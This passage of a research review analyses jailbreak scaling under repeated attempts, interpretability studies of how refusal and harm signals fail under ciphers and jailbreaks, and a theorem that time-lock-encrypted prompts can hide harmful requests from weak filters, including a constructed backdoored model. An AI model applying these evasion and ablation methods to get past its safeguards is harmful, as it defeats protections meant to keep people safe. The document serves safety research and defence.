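Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above the mean. The invented examples below use a mean degree of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Interval | Position above the mean | *p* | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 1 to 3 standard deviations | 0.157 | 1.00 |
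| 0.40 to 0.50 | 2 to 4 standard deviations | 0.023 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 3 to 5 standard deviations | 0.0013 | 0.13 |

Moving the interval by 0.05 divides *p* by about 7, and moving it another 0.05 divides *p* by about a further 17. Modest differences between requests therefore produce the wide spread of *p* that a power law requires.

Wang and colleagues calculated *p* for each request, applied the repeated-attempt formula and averaged the results. They then fitted a straight line to the curve between 10 and 1,000 attempts, using scales on which a power law appears as a straight line. The fit improved as they included more requests, and with 150 requests, the line accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the points (R² = 0.998).

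However, this R² compares the line with the curve that the interval model produced, not with harmful responses from a language model. It shows that the interval model can generate something close to a power law. Wang and colleagues say that the calculated values are in a similar range to the experimental ones, but give no figure for how closely the two agree.

R² also tends to be high for any curve that rises steadily. For the three requests in the first table, a straight line fitted to the results at 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts has an R² of 0.96, even though the slope of the curve doubles between the first half and the second.

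Distributions of *p* unrelated to obfuscation can do as well as the interval model. One example is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two constants, α and β. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the ASR is 37% after 10 attempts, 67% after 100 and 83% after 1,000, and a straight line fits with an R² of 0.999.

Even a perfect fit would not determine where the interval lies. With a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval from 0.10 to 0.20 gives the same *p*, and therefore the same success curve, as the interval from 0.40 to 0.50. But the first interval would mean that only unusually light disguises succeed, which is the opposite of what the interval model is meant to explain.

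The normal distribution is another weak point. When *p* is small, it depends on rare variations far from the mean, but Wang and colleagues checked the distribution with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is most sensitive near the middle. A distribution could pass that test and still give a badly wrong estimate of how many variations lie three standard deviations from the mean.

### Looking for patterns in successful variations

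If the interval model is right, the successful variations of a request should all have obfuscation degrees between *a* and *b*. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in the successful variations, though not for this one. They gave language models lists of successful and unsuccessful variations and asked them to describe each list, but the descriptions showed no notable difference. They also found no significant relation between the kind of change and the content of the request.

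This is only mild evidence against the interval model, because a language model reading two lists of scrambled sentences could easily miss a difference in average embedding distance, and nobody calculated the degrees.

Resending the same text raises a stronger objection to the interval model. Hughes and colleagues took variations that had succeeded once and resent each one 100 times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of each token is. The variations succeeded again in 46% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The text's obfuscation degree was the same each time, so a sharp interval would have made every repeat succeed. The interval model needs at least one more factor, for the chance that a language model complies with a variation inside the interval.

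Random changes to the text still increase the attack success rate (ASR). On three leading language models, the ASR was 3.5 to 22 times as high with 500 variations as with 500 repeats of the unaltered request. These results fit a theory in which the text determines the probability of success and the outcome of each attempt is random.

Some requests are also harder than others on almost every language model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, the rank correlation between most pairs of language models was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. The spread of *p* therefore seems to come partly from the requests. The interval model could allow for this if a request's thresholds were similar across language models, but so could any model that gives each request its own *p*.

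### A Beta distribution of success rates

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make no claim about why *p* varies. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution across requests, which gives, for large *n*,

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The fraction is a constant, so the share of requests that have never succeeded falls as a power law with exponent α. This matches the law of Hughes and colleagues when the ASR is near 100%, because −ln(ASR) is then close to 1 − ASR. The two laws differ at lower rates; for an ASR of 41%, −ln(ASR) is 0.89 and 1 − ASR is 0.59.

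Feng and colleagues forecast the share of requests that will still fail after *N* attempts by multiplying the share that still fail after a smaller number, *n*, by (*n*/*N*) to the power α. If 30% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 0.30 × 0.1^0.4, or about 12%.

Beta forecasts of the attack success rate (ASR) were tested with three jailbreak methods, two language models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which inserts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It fails because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, when its chance of success per attempt, *p*, could easily be 0.01. In one case the true rate was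 92.6%, the Beta forecast was 89.4% and the simpler forecast was 77.2%.

The same experiments show why results from a single attempt can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes succeeded less often on the first attempt than text from a program trained to write jailbreaks, but more often within 15 attempts.

Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when α is small, although they state the opposite. A tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by 10 if α is 1, but by only 1.26 if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues also note that the fitted constants are specific to a particular combination of requests, jailbreak method, language model and judge.

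### From a power law to exponential growth

In the Beta distribution, some requests can have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for a minimum. Their formula for the share of failures after many attempts is, in simplified notation,

$$1-\mathrm{ASR} \approx C\,n^{-s}e^{-rn}.$$

The constant *r* depends on the most resistant requests. If *r* is zero, *p* can approach zero for these requests and the formula is a power law. If *r* is 0.01, even the most resistant request has about a 1% chance of success on each attempt, so the exponential factor falls to 0.90 after 10 attempts, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00005 after 1,000. The curve looks like a power law at first and becomes exponential after about 1/*r* attempts.

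Halder and colleagues derive both kinds of growth from a spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet. Its stable states form clusters, one of which they label unsafe. Text added to a prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards the unsafe cluster. Success grows with repeated attempts as a power law when the field is weak and exponentially when it is strong.

The experiments broadly match this account. Without added text, the attack success rate (ASR) grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. With text optimised to overcome refusals, the curves for several open language models bent as the formula predicts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then had at least about a 10% chance of answering even the most resistant requests. A stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law even with the added text.

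Halder and colleagues generated many responses to the same prompt instead of varying the text, so these experiments do not test the interval model. The obfuscation degree was constant, and attempts differed only because the language model sampled its tokens randomly. The strength of their "field" corresponds to the length of the added text, which does not measure disguise.

### The barrier model

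Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the change to exponential growth. Biroli's model, published in September 2026, treats a harmful response as an escape over a barrier. In simplified notation, the chance that one response to variation *v* of request *q* is harmful is

$$p_{q,v} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{-B_q - V_{q,v}/T}\right).$$

*B* is a barrier fixed by the request, *V* is an additional barrier that changes with each random variation, and *T* is the temperature. If *B* = 2, *V* = 1 and *T* = 1, then *p* is about 0.05. Another variation of the same request might have *V* = 0.2, which raises *p* to about 0.11.

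Five numbers describe a language model's resistance to one kind of variation. The first two are the average and spread of *B* across requests. The next two are the average and spread of a quantity that controls how large *V* tends to be for each request. The fifth is the correlation between that quantity and *B*.

When each variation gets only one response, the success curve depends only on each request's average *p*. In the barrier model, the logarithm of that average is roughly normally distributed across requests. Two numbers are then enough to draw the curve, as with the Beta distribution, so the curve tests much less of the model than one would expect from its five numbers. The barrier model has fewer requests with extremely small *p* than the Beta distribution does, so as attempts accumulate, failures fall faster and the exponent rises instead of staying constant.

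Biroli tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 400 harmful requests. The table shows the exponent for how fast failures were falling at each point, according to two automatic judges.

| Variations tried | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Barrier model, HarmBench judge | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

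The numbers rise steadily across the columns, and the barrier model matches this rise closely. A pure power law in the share of failures would give the same number in every column, so the rise is good evidence against such a law for this language model.

Biroli also compared the formulas' forecasts by fitting each one to results from up to 100 variations per request and using it to predict the share of failures at up to 10,000. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.30 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of two and 0.03 means it was wrong by about 7%.

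| Language model | Judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The barrier model is the most accurate in every comparison, but its forecasts required many responses. Biroli collected 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 in the run being predicted. Feng and colleagues forecast from only 100 responses per request. The barrier model's advantage also depends on the data. On a second set of 200 requests, its error was 0.11 under the Granite judge, against 0.19 for the Beta distribution. Under stricter judging, all the formulas were about equally accurate.

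### Why the exponential part may be an artefact

Biroli argues that the change to exponential growth can come from testing too few requests. Once the easier requests have succeeded, only the hardest one is left, and a single request's failure rate always falls exponentially. In the first table, this happens after about 1,000 attempts, when only the request with a *p* of 0.001 still fails often. A larger set would probably include harder requests, so the exponential part would start later.

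When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part started later in larger subsets. If it reflected a fixed minimum in the language model's behaviour, its starting point would eventually stop moving as the subsets grew. The limited number of requests explains the change in Biroli's own data. This explanation may not apply to the results of Halder and colleagues, because their optimised text may have given every request a substantial chance of success.

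Errors by the judge can produce the same effect. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes gives every request an apparent *p* of at least 0.01, so the measured curve becomes exponential after about 100 attempts. The curve for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became exponential at about 100 attempts when Granite was the judge. A person checked 97 responses that only Granite had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found that two were harmful.

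Uniform judging errors are a less likely explanation for the results of Halder and colleagues, because their judge's scores showed almost no minimum when they sent the requests without added text. The added text might still have made responses harder to judge.

A wider check of 500 responses raises doubts about how well all these curves measure harm. Only 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. Both judges passed 95% of the four million responses as safe, but three of the 96 checked from this group were harmful. At that rate, the group would contain about 119,000 harmful responses, compared with about 29,000 among those that at least one judge flagged. The barrier model predicts each judge's verdicts well, but it may not predict harm.

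Biroli tested only open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments created variations by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token, not by changing the text. One control experiment used character changes on a single model and 100 requests. Its results supported the same general form but gave different constants.

### When attempts are not really different

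The repeated-attempt formula fails if the attempts are copies of each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this fault in their own experiment, as they report in *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026). They had sent the same encoded text to a language model 100 times at a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed, so the responses barely varied. Each response looked normal, but together they amounted to a single attempt. The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

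They had estimated success by counting. If *k* of *M* stored responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *n* contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{n}\Big/\binom{M}{n}.$$

If five of 100 responses are successes, a random selection of ten contains at least one success 42% of the time. This is true however the responses were produced, but it gives a person's chance of succeeding within ten attempts only if the responses came from attempts that really differed.

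As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio can signal a fault but doesn't prove one, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful variations at a temperature of 0, most either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time. Suppose 7 of 100 requests always succeed with a given text and the other 93 never do. The average *p* is 0.07, and the ASR stays at 7% from the first attempt to the 1,000th. Treating *p* as 0.07 for every request would incorrectly predict an ASR of 52% after ten attempts.

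Repeated attempts can also be partly independent. Suppose half of a request's variations each succeed 20% of the time and the other half never succeed. Ten new variations give a 65% chance of at least one success, but ten responses to one randomly chosen variation give only 45%, because that variation may never work. A study therefore needs to report the number of different texts sent as well as the number of responses collected.

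### A test that could separate the models

The interval model depends on the degree of obfuscation in each successful attempt, but none of these success curves uses it. The nearest evidence comes from Biroli, who tested six strengths of noise on the same 100 requests with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. From the weakest noise to the strongest, the median success rate for one attempt was 0.1%, 0.5%, 2.9%, 4.5%, 3.2% and 3.9%. A recognition threshold would produce the initial rise. A recovery threshold should eventually make success fall again, but the rate only levelled off. Stronger noise might have produced a fall, or the Granite judge might have hidden one by flagging garbled responses as successes.

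A direct test would measure the obfuscation degree of every variation and plot the success rate against it, separately for each request. The interval model predicts a peak between *a* and *b*. Researchers would need several responses to each variation, since chance affects the outcome even when the text is the same. They could then see whether variations with equal degrees have similar success rates. The barrier model allows large differences between such variations because it does not link *V* to the degree. The Beta distribution makes no prediction about individual variations.

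The interval model also makes a prediction that is easier to disprove. Suppose researchers have estimated in advance that a request's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.50. With a standard deviation of 0.05, *p* should be 0.023 at a mean degree of 0.30, rise to 0.68 at 0.45, and fall back to 0.023 at 0.60. The Beta and barrier models cannot predict these changes because their constants have to be fitted again for each strength of variation.

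## What model internals show about understanding and refusal

The interval model supposes that whatever triggers refusal in a network no longer recognizes a disguised request, while the rest of the network can still interpret it. A language model's replies cannot confirm this, because it might also answer when it has detected the harm but the detection doesn't trigger a refusal. Several studies have therefore examined the internals of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to see where signals of harm appear and disappear.

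### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that holds what the network has computed about the text so far. Layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Researchers find a linear direction for harm by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1) would differ by (2, 0), so the direction would run along the first number. A new request with the activation (2.5, 4) would be closer to the harmful average along that direction, because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1 and the second number has no effect. A probe is similar, but learns the weight of each number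 from labelled examples.

The network may not use every signal that researchers can read. To test whether it uses a particular signal, they add a direction to the activations (steering) or disable a component (ablation), then check whether the output changes.

### Safety attention heads

The idea that safety depends on very few components comes largely from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. For each harmful request, they found the attention head that most changed the model's output probabilities when disabled. They disabled heads by making them attend equally to all earlier tokens. Disabling one head raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b. Most heads had a negligible effect.

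Both models come from the same base model, so this evidence covers only one family. The size of the effect also depended on the kind of ablation. When the team chose heads for a whole set of requests, forcing those heads to attend equally raised Llama-2's attack success rate by more than 60 percentage points on average, but shrinking their output almost to zero never raised it by more than three points. Other heads may compensate for a head that contributes almost nothing, but not for one that passes on distorted information.

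Later evidence suggests refusal is less concentrated in some models. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, disabled the head that seemed to start the refusal process in Phi-4-mini, a small open model. Human readers still counted 32 of 33 responses as refusals. Refusals fell to 8 of 33 only when Frank intervened on ten heads in different layers.

Wang and colleagues base the interval model on the research into safety heads. They suggest that a disguise can move harmful meaning to parts of the network that these few heads do not check. They could not see GPT-4o's activations, so they inferred this effect from its replies.

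The number of heads is a poor guide to how much they cover, since a single head can draw on every earlier token. Zhou, Yu and colleagues also replaced Llama-2-7b-chat's attention parameters with those from before its safety training, and the model stayed almost as safe. The heads' ability to pick out harmful content therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training, like the rest of the model's ability to read. That makes it less obvious that disguised text would defeat the heads before it defeats the rest of the model's reading ability. No one outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o has comparable heads.

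Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured attention head activity during successful jailbreaks. They compared harmless requests, harmful requests that a model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same harmful requests that it answered. About 10,000 attempts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. Of the 416 heads they analysed in Llama-3-8B, 21, mostly in the earliest layers, responded to plain harmful requests but were much less active under jailbreaks. Another 17, mainly in middle layers, responded more strongly under jailbreaks, and 80 barely changed.

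Suppressing eight of the 21 heads raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from about zero to 95%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to 4%. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to stop refusal, even though other heads still respond to the request.

It is less clear how much of this surviving response concerns harm. Average activity in the middle layers was lower under jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests, by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. The heads that became more active responded mostly to the text the jailbreak added, not to the harmful request, so part of the signal may reflect the jailbreak's style. Most of these jailbreaks surround a request with other text rather than disguising it, so they are only indirect evidence about disguised requests.

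### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these models, fixed marker tokens follow the user's instruction and signal the model's turn to reply. The researchers read activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last marker. Removing the markers reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, and the other two models also refused less, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

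They then looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests mostly resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the markers they resembled accepted harmless requests. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern.

The team calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. To distinguish the two, the team asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm, a task where the directions would push the answer opposite ways. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding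 the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the first direction affects the model's judgement of harm and the second mainly affects whether it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to study jailbreaks, scoring each request by whether its activations were closer to the harmful or the harmless average. The table shows how often the score still indicated harm for requests that the models answered.

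| Model | Meaningless suffix added | Jailbreak template added | Persuasive rewording | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 42% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 100% | 65% | 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 54% | 75% | 55% |

In most of the suffix and template cases, the model's internals showed a harm signal, but the model answered anyway. On both Llama models, the signal disappeared most often under persuasion, the only one of the three jailbreaks that rewords the request itself. Persuasion may therefore be a better guide to disguised requests than the other two, though none of the three was an encoding.

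The score correctly classified as harmless between 79% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it was not high for every request. But the comparison did not include harmless requests with the same suffixes or templates, so the suffixes and templates themselves could have raised the score. The cut-off between harmful and harmless was also a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best value may differ.

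Their work changes the interpretation of an earlier result. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four open models. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models, which suggested that they worked by making requests seem harmless. But the team measured the signal at the end of the instruction markers, where Zhao and colleagues later found mainly information about refusal, so a low value might only mean that the model was about to comply.

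When Ball and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, they still found a reduction, though a smaller one in three of the four models. The size of the reduction also did not clearly correspond to the jailbreak's success rate. One jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5-14B with only a modest reduction. The study left out Base64 and ROT13, so it provides little evidence about encodings.

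### Linking refusal to harmfulness

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept measuring while the models wrote their answers. They compared three kinds of successful jailbreak. Giving the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewriting the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and hiding the request in computer code, the closest of the three to text obfuscation, suppressed both.

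The rewriting result is puzzling because a model with an active refusal signal should have refused. Chua and colleagues plotted the signal from a single late layer, and that signal may not be the one that determines the response.

The harmfulness signal returned once the model was writing a harmful answer. It was strong for the persona and rewriting jailbreaks and weaker for code. By then the model had already begun to comply, and the signal did not stop it. The signal may also come from the harmful text the model has just written, so it does not prove that the model understood the request at that point.

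The team then trained the models so that harmful requests would activate both directions. For each harmful request, the training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}}),$$

where each *p* is the cosine between the model's activation and the direction, and *m* is a target. If *m* is 0.5, a request with a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4. Training therefore raises the refusal value. A similar penalty lowers both values on harmless requests, and the same method applies to the start of the answer.

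Across four jailbreaks, the method reduced the average attack success rate to about 21% of its original level on both models. The formula does not directly reward the two signals for rising together, but they became more closely aligned during training. The method also trains the model on written refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Probes on encoded text

Ciphers offer a clearer test of whether a model must recover the meaning of a disguised request to recognize it as harmful, because a model may be unable to read a cipher until it is trained to. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tested probes trained only on plain text. On five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not read, the probes had an AUROC of about 60%, close to guessing. After the model learned the ciphers, their AUROC reached up to 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

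When the model learned to decode the text, probes could also detect a signal of harm in the model's internals. This is evidence against a strong version of the interval model, in which a network can understand a coded request yet contain no signal that the request is harmful. It does not show that the network would use the signal to refuse. Because the probes were built to score whole exchanges, some of the signal may have come from the reply.

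A high AUROC also does not guarantee that a working safeguard would catch these requests. Suppose harmful requests in plain text score between 4 and 6, harmless ones score between 0 and 1, and the safeguard flags anything above 3. If a cipher lowers the harmful scores to between 2 and 2.5 and the harmless ones to below 0, the safeguard would flag none of the harmful requests, but the AUROC would still be 100% because every harmful request scores above every harmless one.

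This may partly explain a less encouraging result in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which studies services that let customers train a company's model on their own data. An attacker can use such a service to teach the model a cipher. Probes trained only on plain text were poor at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers. The probes were scored by accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, and they used only one layer of a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, at the last token.

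Accuracy improved sharply when the training examples included even one family of ciphers. With several ciphers in the training data, the probe detected 96.8% of harmful requests in a new variant of a familiar cipher and 99.5% in a cipher from a new family. However, the benchmark contained no harmless requests in cipher, so a probe that treated all encoded text as harmful would have scored perfectly on the cipher tests. The plain-text probes in the other study could not have learned this shortcut, because their training data included no ciphers.

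The same work found that harm was readable along many separate directions. After the researchers removed the direction a probe used, they could fit a new probe to what remained, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the first 100 directions. A low reading along one direction is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent harm.

### Following a cipher through the layers

Frank found that a gate head in layer 13 of Phi-4-mini responds to sensitive content and activates later heads that strengthen the push towards refusal. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B have similar arrangements. Frank then gave all three models requests written in a letter-substitution cipher, with examples from which they could infer the mapping.

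The cipher reduced the peak signal of sensitive content by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. At Phi-4-mini's gate, encoded requests looked like harmless ones. Their signal rose above the harmless level between layers 24 and 29, too late for the gate to use it.

To check whether the later parts of the refusal process still worked, Frank copied the gate's activation from the plain version of each request into the encoded version. An automatic scorer then counted 58 refusals among 120 responses, compared with none for the cipher alone. The later parts could evidently still produce refusals when the gate had its activation from the plain request. The same test produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but this is weak evidence because that model had refused only nine of the 120 plain requests.

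As Frank points out, the late rise could come from processing the cipher itself, so it does not show that Phi-4-mini had understood the request. The models mostly responded by decoding the text or treating it as a puzzle, so few of their responses would count towards the operative understanding rate. The experiment shows that recognition fails under a cipher, but the interval model also requires recovery to outlast recognition, which the experiment does not show.

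### Three internal failures

These studies point to three ways in which a safeguard inside a model can fail.

| Failure | What happens | Can an interval model describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not represented | No part of the network forms a usable signal of harm | Yes, if the model still recovers the task |
| Harm represented too late | The signal forms after the stage that could start a refusal | Partly |
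| Harm represented but not acted on | The signal forms in time but does not lead to refusal | No, unless *a* changes its meaning |

When a network does not represent harm, the outcome depends on whether it has recovered the task. Before Llama-3.1-8B learned the five ciphers, it probably understood neither the task nor the harm in requests written in them, which places those requests above *b*. A request falls in the vulnerable interval only if the model recovers the task without representing the harm. Some persuasive rewordings seem to have this effect, and requests hidden in code may too. But a weak signal along one direction doesn't rule out that the network represented harm elsewhere.

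If heavier disguises take more layers to decode, a harm signal that arrives too late could produce a vulnerable interval. In an invented example, a request's meaning becomes clear at layer 5 + 20*x*, where *x* is the obfuscation degree. A gate at layer 13 can detect harm only up to *x* = 0.4. If the model can still use the meaning as late as layer 25, it recovers tasks up to *x* = 1. The vulnerable interval then runs from 0.4 to 1, even though harm and task become clear at the same layer.

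The invented example also shows why a text's obfuscation degree alone would not predict the outcome. If the model first wrote out the request in plain words, the copy would have a degree of zero and its meaning would be clear at layer 5, in time for the gate. The threshold *a* would effectively rise even though the disguised text had not changed. This fits the blurred-image tests by Song and colleagues, in which transcribing and checking the text first restored refusals, but the computational overload hypothesis predicts the same improvement.

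The interval model has a more basic problem when a network represents harm but does not act on it. Meaningless suffixes and jailbreak templates leave the request's own wording unchanged, so its obfuscation degree is zero, yet models often answered even when they internally represented the request as harmful. One could redefine *a* as the degree at which refusals stop for any reason. The curve might still fit, but *a* would no longer mark where the safeguard stops understanding the text, and improving the safeguard's ability to decode disguised text would not necessarily restore refusal.

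To distinguish these failures for a particular disguise, researchers would need to use a probe at every layer across a range of obfuscation degrees, include harmless requests in the same disguise, and check separately that the model recovered each task. Each study here includes some of these measurements, mostly on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-4o, or someone with the developer's permission, could make these measurements on it.

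## Filters that understand less than the model they protect

The filters that screen requests are usually much smaller than the language models they protect. When a filter does the recognising, the recognition threshold *a* depends on what the filter can read, while the recovery threshold *b* depends on what the language model can read. If a developer upgrades the language model but keeps the old filter, *b* may rise while *a* stays the same, which widens the vulnerable interval. A probe partly avoids this problem because it reads the language model's own activations, whereas a filter reads only the text.

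### Puzzles that take a fixed time to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages that could only be read later. The maker can produce a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set number of steps to solve it.

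The standard puzzle uses repeated squaring. For example, the solver starts from 3 and squares ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the solution is 4. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors do not help.

The maker has a shortcut because they chose the two prime numbers, 7 and 11, that multiply to 77. In general, for primes *p* and *q* with product *n*, a starting number *r* that shares no factor with *n*, and *t* squarings,

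$$r^{2^t} \bmod n = r^{\,2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)} \bmod n.$$

Here (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 6 × 10 = 60, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The maker therefore only needs to compute 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. With numbers this small, a solver could find the primes or notice that the results repeat, but real puzzles use primes too large for either to be practical.

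Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut of their own. Cryptographers assume they do because decades of research have not found one, although a large quantum computer could find the primes.

### The theorem and its quantifiers

Let *M* be a language model that takes time *t* to produce each token, and let *G* be a source of innocent prompts, such as a program that imitates ordinary users. In simplified form, the theorem is

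$$\exists\,\varepsilon\;\;\forall M, G\;\;\exists M', G'\;\;\forall F \text{ with running time } o(t^{\varepsilon}):\;\; F \text{ cannot distinguish } G' \text{ from } G.$$

For every *M* and *G*, there is a second language model *M*′ and a second source *G*′ whose prompts make *M*′ give harmful help. No filter *F* that runs in *o*(*t*^ε) time, meaning its running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, can distinguish the two sources' prompts much better than chance. The constant ε lies between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were a million steps, *t*^ε would be 1,000 steps.

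A filter that cannot distinguish the sources flags nearly the same share of prompts from each. If it flags 1% of the innocent prompts, it also flags about 1% of the harmful ones, so its harm gap is close to zero. A filter that rejected every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, so the theorem covers only filters that accept most innocent prompts.

In the proof, *G* uses random digits to choose between words. *G*′ writes in the same way but replaces the random digits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. A filter that runs too briefly to solve the puzzle can't distinguish either from random digits, so it can't tell the finished prompt from an innocent one. *M*′ recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers as *M* would have answered it in plain text. On nearly all ordinary prompts, *M*′ finds no hidden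 request and behaves exactly like *M*.

The theorem applies only if the innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message. It would not apply to a service that accepted only a short list of fixed questions.

The construction is an extreme case of the interval model. If the obfuscation degree is the number of squarings needed to solve the puzzle, *a* depends on how many squarings the filter has time to compute, and *b* on how many *M*′ has time to compute. Every puzzle that needs between *a* and *b* squarings is in the vulnerable interval.

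### What follows for deployed models

The theorem does not show that any deployed model is vulnerable. An ordinary language model does not reconstruct the random choices behind a prompt or look for puzzles in them, so the prompts from *G*′ would not make it give harmful help. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make the same point about fixed, honestly trained models in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem.

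Ball and colleagues accept that their constructed model is contrived, but argue that the result still matters because flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. One example they give is the 2016 attack on the blockchain platform Ethereum, which took more than $60 million. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that this particular flaw will appear in real models.

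Their better argument is that a regulator that cannot inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every possible model, including *M*′. The theorem implies that no fast filter can do this, so the regulator cannot certify an unknown model as safe just because it has a fast filter. But if a developer has good evidence that its model has no hidden mode, the theorem gives the developer no reason to expect its filter to fail.

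*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, concludes that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem does not establish this, because one tenth of *t* eventually exceeds *t*^ε as *t* grows, so a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's time is not ruled out. A filter as able as the model can also fail, as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet filter did in the letter-mapping test.

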